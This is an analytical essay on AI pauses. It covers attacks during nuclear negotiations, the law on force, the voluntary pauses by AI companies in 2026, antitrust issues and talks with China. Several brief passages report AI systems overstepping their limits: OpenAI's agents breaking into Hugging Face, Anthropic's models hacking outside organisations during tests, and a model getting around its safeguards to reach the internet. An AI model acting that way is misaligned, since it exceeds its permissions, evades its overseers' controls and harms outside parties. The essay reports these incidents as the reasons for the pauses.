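In all four cases since 1941, Israel attacked while the United States was conducting or proposing the diplomacy. A party outside the talks cannot sign the deal or negotiate its terms, but it may bear much of the risk if the deal is bad. Israel, for example, was within range of Iran's missiles, while the United States itself was not. An outsider may also gain more from an attack than a participant would, because it doesn't lose a deal it wanted.

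An attack by a country outside the talks can draw a participant into the war. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran while the United States was negotiating with it, and nine days later the United States bombed Iran too. Iran had to assume that the United States had either approved the Israeli attack or failed to restrain an ally, and either would make American promises less valuable.

Fighting elsewhere can also disrupt talks. On 18 June 2026, one day after Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum to end the war, Switzerland confirmed that follow-up talks would not take place, according to The Business Times' *US-Iran peace talks in Geneva called off, clouding prospects for lasting truce* (2026). Israeli strikes in Lebanon had delayed the talks, which opened on 21 June, as The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026) reports. An outsider can also block an agreement by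 lobbying alone, as China tried to do in 1941.

Efforts to restrain states outside the talks have had mixed results. Johnson's requests delayed Israel's attack by about two weeks in 1967, but he had little to offer in return for more time. Israel held back during the interim Iran deal of 2013 to 2015, when inspectors were at the enrichment plants every day. It had no comparable assurance when it attacked in 2007 and 2025. If the United States and China negotiated a pause, each would need to show its worried allies what inspectors were finding, and might have to promise them protection if the talks failed. Allies would find that promise easier to believe if they had a say in deciding when the talks had failed.

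China and the United States would both be parties to the talks, though, and each is much more able to attack the other's AI programme than any third country is. The Iranian cases are a better guide to what a frightened ally might do than to how two nuclear powers negotiating directly would behave.

### The next offer to negotiate

An attack during talks gives the victim a reason to refuse later talks. In September 1967 the Arab League, meeting in Khartoum, ruled out negotiations with Israel. After Pearl Harbor the United States fought until Japan surrendered, instead of seeking the limited settlement Japanese leaders had hoped for.

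But countries attacked during talks do sometimes return to them. Iran resumed talks with the United States less than eight months after the attacks of June 2025. After the attacks of February 2026, it accepted a ceasefire in about five weeks and signed the memorandum in June. It had suffered heavy damage and had few other ways to end the sanctions and the bombing, so its return is better evidence that it needed a deal than that it trusted the other side. Distrust continued to affect the talks. At the June meeting, Iran's delegation protested to the Americans because Trump had just threatened new attacks. Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

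The Syrian case went more smoothly, perhaps because both sides kept quiet. Israel did not admit the strike until 2018, which spared Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a public humiliation he might have felt he had to avenge. Eight months after the strike, Israel and Syria announced that they were holding indirect peace talks through Turkey. A strike that took a large AI data centre offline would be harder to keep secret, because the centre's customers would notice within minutes.

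Attacks can also make the next agreement harder to verify. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of uranium they had measured a few weeks earlier. If a state bombed a declared data centre, the victim would probably expel foreign inspectors and stop updating its register of chips, since the attacker might have used both to choose its target. Other governments would then hesitate to declare their own sites.

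In the test for waiting, even a perceived one-in-five chance of attack made a party much less willing to keep talking. Chinese negotiators have seen the United States join one attack on Iran in 2025 and help launch another in 2026, both while talks were under way or planned. They might think an attack on China very unlikely because it has nuclear weapons, but still want more protection against covert sabotage before declaring anything. Mazarr's proposed mutual promise not to attack each other's AI programmes would be a sensible first agenda item.

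### How often this happens

The five cases are in the comparison only because an attack happened, so they cannot show how often negotiations end in one. Estimating that would require also counting every similar negotiation during which nobody attacked. Attacks would be common if there were 20 such negotiations, but rare if there were 500. Israel also carried out or joined four of the five attacks, so the cases are hardly independent.

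Even a complete count of the attacks would not show whether the talks caused them, because governments negotiate hardest when they already fear a war. Researchers would have to compare equally dangerous disputes with and without talks to learn whether talks raise or lower the danger.

Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) contains the best-known count of pre-emptive wars. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found only three that qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. He argues that the political harm from attacking first usually outweighs the military benefits. The prospect of such harm restrained Israel in October 1973, when Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but refused to strike first because she needed American support.

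That finding is reassuring about the spiral of fear that Schelling described, but less so about AI, because Reiter's count was not designed to cover preventive attacks or covert sabotage. It leaves out Pearl Harbor because Japan feared being cut off from supplies and outbuilt more than it feared an imminent American attack. It also leaves out raids like the one in 2007, because it counts only wars.

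In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. Three conditions made this more likely: the two states had fought each other before, the target was highly autocratic, and the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that governments respond mainly to how threatening they would find a particular country if it had nuclear weapons.

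By these measures, the United States and China are a worrying pair. They fought in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is an autocracy, although its autocracy is relevant only to the risk of an American attack on China. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and a state that already has them can retaliate with much greater force. Their data also include attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. In 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea's reactor, then negotiated, so a government may be likely to consider an attack but much less likely to order one.

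Neither study records whether negotiations were open. A researcher could add this to Fuhrmann and Kreps's data by noting, for each pair of states in each year, whether they were negotiating, whether a standstill was in force and whether inspectors were present. The result would be uncertain because there have been so few attacks, but it would be better evidence than any selection of famous cases.

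### Whether force can be lawful while talks continue

The UN Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully and bans the use of force against other states. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this phrase literally, to mean that a state may defend itself only once an attack has begun. On their reading, none of the four attacks since 1945 would be lawful unless the attacker could show that it was already under attack, regardless of how the talks were going.

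Many others accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually start from an 1841 letter about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces had destroyed. In the letter, US secretary of state Daniel Webster said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A negotiation due to resume in two days suggests that there was both a choice of means and time to deliberate.

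Self-defence must also be necessary. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who reported to the UN's International Law Commission in 1980, took this to mean that the state must have no other way of halting the attack. Open talks are evidence of another way, but not proof. A state need not wait for a conference to end if enemy bombers are already in the air, and talks with one government may not remove a threat from another.

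Defenders of early action say the legal test should be whether a state is about to lose its last chance to protect itself. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, included a version of this test in principles he published in 2012, listing the likelihood of another opportunity for effective action among the factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. He wrote the principles for attacks by armed groups, and applying them to a state's weapons programme goes well beyond that purpose. Under a last-chance test, negotiations can strengthen the case for force if the other side is using them to bury its centrifuges or start its reactor.

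Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor started operating and said that a later strike would spread radiation. The Security Council, including the United States, rejected the argument and unanimously condemned the attack. Governments said much less about Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, which neither country wanted to discuss. Some lawyers take such silence as a sign that the law is loosening, while others reply that states often keep quiet for political reasons.

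The dispute returned in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as an existential and imminent threat. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argued that the attack was illegal because there was little evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Israel's defenders replied that the two countries had exchanged missile strikes in 2024 and were already in an armed conflict, so Israel did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. Critics answered that a lull of several months had ended any right to respond to those strikes. The IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its obligations did not authorise anyone to use force.

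A state that bombed a data centre to stop a training run would have an even weaker case under the ordinary rules, because training a model is neither an armed attack nor clear evidence that one is coming. Covert sabotage is harder to classify. Many lawyers would call a cyber operation a use of force only if its effects were comparable to a physical attack's, so wrecking a cooling system might qualify, but corrupting a training run might not. The sabotage would probably still violate the target's sovereignty.

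MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid the problem by having parties consent in advance to attacks on violators. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such open-ended consent to force against itself, and a country that never joined would not have consented at all. The draft could add a rule that no party may attack while an inspection it has requested is still possible.

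## Pauses among AI developers

An AI company that waits for its competitors to agree to a pause risks losing customers, whereas a state that waits for its rivals could lose a war. For a company, acting first means training or releasing a model before the agreement takes effect. A government could also enforce an agreement between companies, but states have no government above them. A pause should therefore be easier to arrange between companies than between states, yet the leading AI developers have never agreed on one, and each pause in 2026 was one company's own decision.

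### A pause that held and one that never began

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were strictest for the most dangerous work.

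There are no known violations from the seven months in between, and Berg later wrote that everyone had complied. He was not neutral, but rival laboratories would have had good reason to report violations.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it said Gemini was better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed.

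The biologists who called for the 1974 pause were giving up their own experiments, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop. The biologists also depended on public money, which governments could withdraw, and had to publish their results to get credit for them, which would have revealed any breach of the pause. AI developers can profit from a model without revealing when or how they trained it.

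The 1974 request was narrower too. It listed the experiments to be paused, left most other genetic research alone and came with plans for a conference. The 2023 limit was set relative to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published, so outsiders could not tell where the limit lay. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones.

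Commercial rivalry may explain much of the difference. Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, was not founded until 1976. The next year, researchers in San Francisco racing a Harvard team to clone the insulin gene used a ring of bacterial DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They broke the rules that followed the moratorium rather than the moratorium itself, but the episode suggests scientists found restraint harder once a valuable prize was close.

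### Promises with conditions

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition is reasonable for one company, since a developer that is level with its rivals may achieve nothing by stopping except giving them the lead. But if every developer adopted it, at most one could pause at a time, and none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

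Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. In June, Anthropic promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would never slow down. Even if each of five rivals were 80 percent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree is only 33 percent.

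In July, leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This was a change from 2023, when the appeal came mostly from outside the companies. But the pauses that followed in August and September came after accidents.

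### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reported in August that the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September.

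Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time because a model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

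| Start (2026) | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training and external hacking tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
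| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

An accident gives a company a reason to stop that customers and investors can understand, but its rivals can blame the company's carelessness and carry on. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, but nothing obliged them to.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

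On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

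Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities in this way would delay their release without pausing development.

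Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed coordination. He said developers should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a "cartel", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an online repost of commentary on the dispute. Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, and Zuckerberg cited the delay to suggest that companies could be careful without an industry-wide slowdown. One careful company is weak evidence for that, because the problem is what the least careful company will do.

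Others doubted that developers should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A common limit tends to protect whoever is ahead. That is a reason to have someone other than the leader write the terms, but a limit may still be necessary.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not choose a common auditor or testing method,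 according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

None of these promises limits how fast a company may train a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Supporters of a slowdown kept campaigning, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, announced Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

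### What has followed since October

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month, mainly to protect the model from theft. In a fuller public account on 30 November, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

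Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He has said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead, and a 90-day wait that only Anthropic observed would use up all of it. If every developer observed the same wait, their order would probably stay the same.

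METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The assessment came out on 5 November, before the later steps, so it provides little evidence of their effect. Anthropic would have had to slow down by about half to return to its earlier pace.

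OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asked other developers to commit to the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also said the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards.

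Other companies kept releasing models during these months, and so did the two that had paused. Freedom Bunker lists these releases:

- On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.
- Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models.
- On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro.
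- On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and, to vetted organisations only, Claude Mythos 5.2.

These dates show that a company that paused could not expect its competitors to wait for it. Developers plan and train their models months ahead and might have released all of these models on the same days anyway, so the dates are not evidence that anyone sped up because a rival had paused.

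### What an agreed pause would need

Developers in an agreed pause would make conditional promises, but a promise that depends on every rival agreeing is unlikely to take effect, as Anthropic's June pledge shows. The pause could instead begin once enough developers had agreed, just as some treaties come into force once enough countries have ratified them. In the earlier example, the chance that at least four of the five rivals agree is 74 percent, compared with 33 percent for all five. The developers that joined would then have to accept that one competitor might not pause.

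Each developer would also need outsiders to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff for METR's study of the company's pace, but had the right to redact anything confidential. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that publishing it could have helped competitors go faster.

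That study was separate from the programme of embedded evaluators, but the same difficulty affects both. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. An evaluator checking a pause would need less access, only enough to confirm that no large training run was under way, and could report this without revealing the company's methods. Rivals would have more reason to believe an evaluator they had chosen together than evaluators each company had hired for itself.

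The agreement would also have to define what triggers the pause and what ends it. Currently, Anthropic decides for itself when a model advances the frontier, which research counts as safety work and when its security is good enough to resume training. OpenAI wants common thresholds, the first based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It suggests measuring progress towards such thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions.

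A perplexity limit has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it would capture gains from algorithms that need fewer chips. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous, so the other tests would be very important.

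Meta might refuse to join such an agreement, and new companies could appear after the others had signed. The signatories could try to cut off a refusing company's access to chips or cloud services, and Nvidia's signature on the White House accord suggests that a chip supplier can be brought into such arrangements. But an agreement among competitors to block another's supplies could be an illegal boycott. A law would work better because it would also bind companies that never signed. Amodei now says legislation is the only way to ensure wide compliance.

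### Competition law

Companies have more reason to keep to a pause when their competitors have promised to pause too, but that promise also makes the pause legally risky. A company can normally stop training whenever it likes. If it stops because its competitors have agreed to stop as well, courts may treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition.

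In September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers trace the coordination to the July statement and say it makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to leaving this to a private deal between the companies.

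The companies can reply that they made no such deal. Several chief executives publicly agreed with an essay, and then each did something different. That is a fairly good defence only because there was no joint pause.

An agreement among developers to pause would need a defence under antitrust law, and the danger of a race might not be enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said the practice led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Judges would probably accept shared safety tests more readily than an agreed halt.

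Existing exemptions offer only partial help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research from the harshest antitrust penalties, so companies could probably use it to study safety together. But it generally does not cover promises to stay out of other research, which a pause would require. The Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, so a president who wanted a pause might try to use it.

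Trump does not want a pause. After Amodei's first essay, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in its safety. Companies can use evaluators and common tests without an exemption, but it is much more doubtful that they could agree to a halt without one. They may still lobby Congress together for a mandatory waiting period, which would spare them from having to make an agreement among themselves if it applied equally to everyone. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions.

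### What company pauses mean for talks between states

A voluntary pause by American companies could in principle reassure China and pressure it to follow, as the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958 did with Washington. The American pauses of 2026 had no such effect on Beijing. Amodei had combined his call with support for chip export controls, and Chinese state media focused on those. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb China's AI. China Daily compared the plan to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

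Chinese officials also have no way to verify a company's schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced the details of its delay. Tech Trenches notes that some of the rise came from index funds that had to buy the stock, but a foreign government might still doubt that the company had given up much. That government would learn more from an evaluator that both countries trusted.

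Negotiators could still learn from the pauses how quickly developers can restart, and how little evaluators need to see to confirm that a training run has stopped. Companies could share both findings with governments without revealing a model's design.

For now, an American promise to pause would be worth little in talks with China unless the US government could bind all of its developers. Meta or Google could continue training while OpenAI and Anthropic complied, and China might treat this as a US breakout. A US law requiring waiting periods and inspections would make the promise more believable, although China would still want to see it enforced.

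Developers could also oppose such a law, or a treaty based on it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A verified agreement with China would largely remove that concern, but he also thinks AI can be built safely and would bring great benefits, and those reasons would still apply if everyone paused. Thezvi has asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, Anthropic might lobby against the agreement even after its American and Chinese rivals had accepted it.
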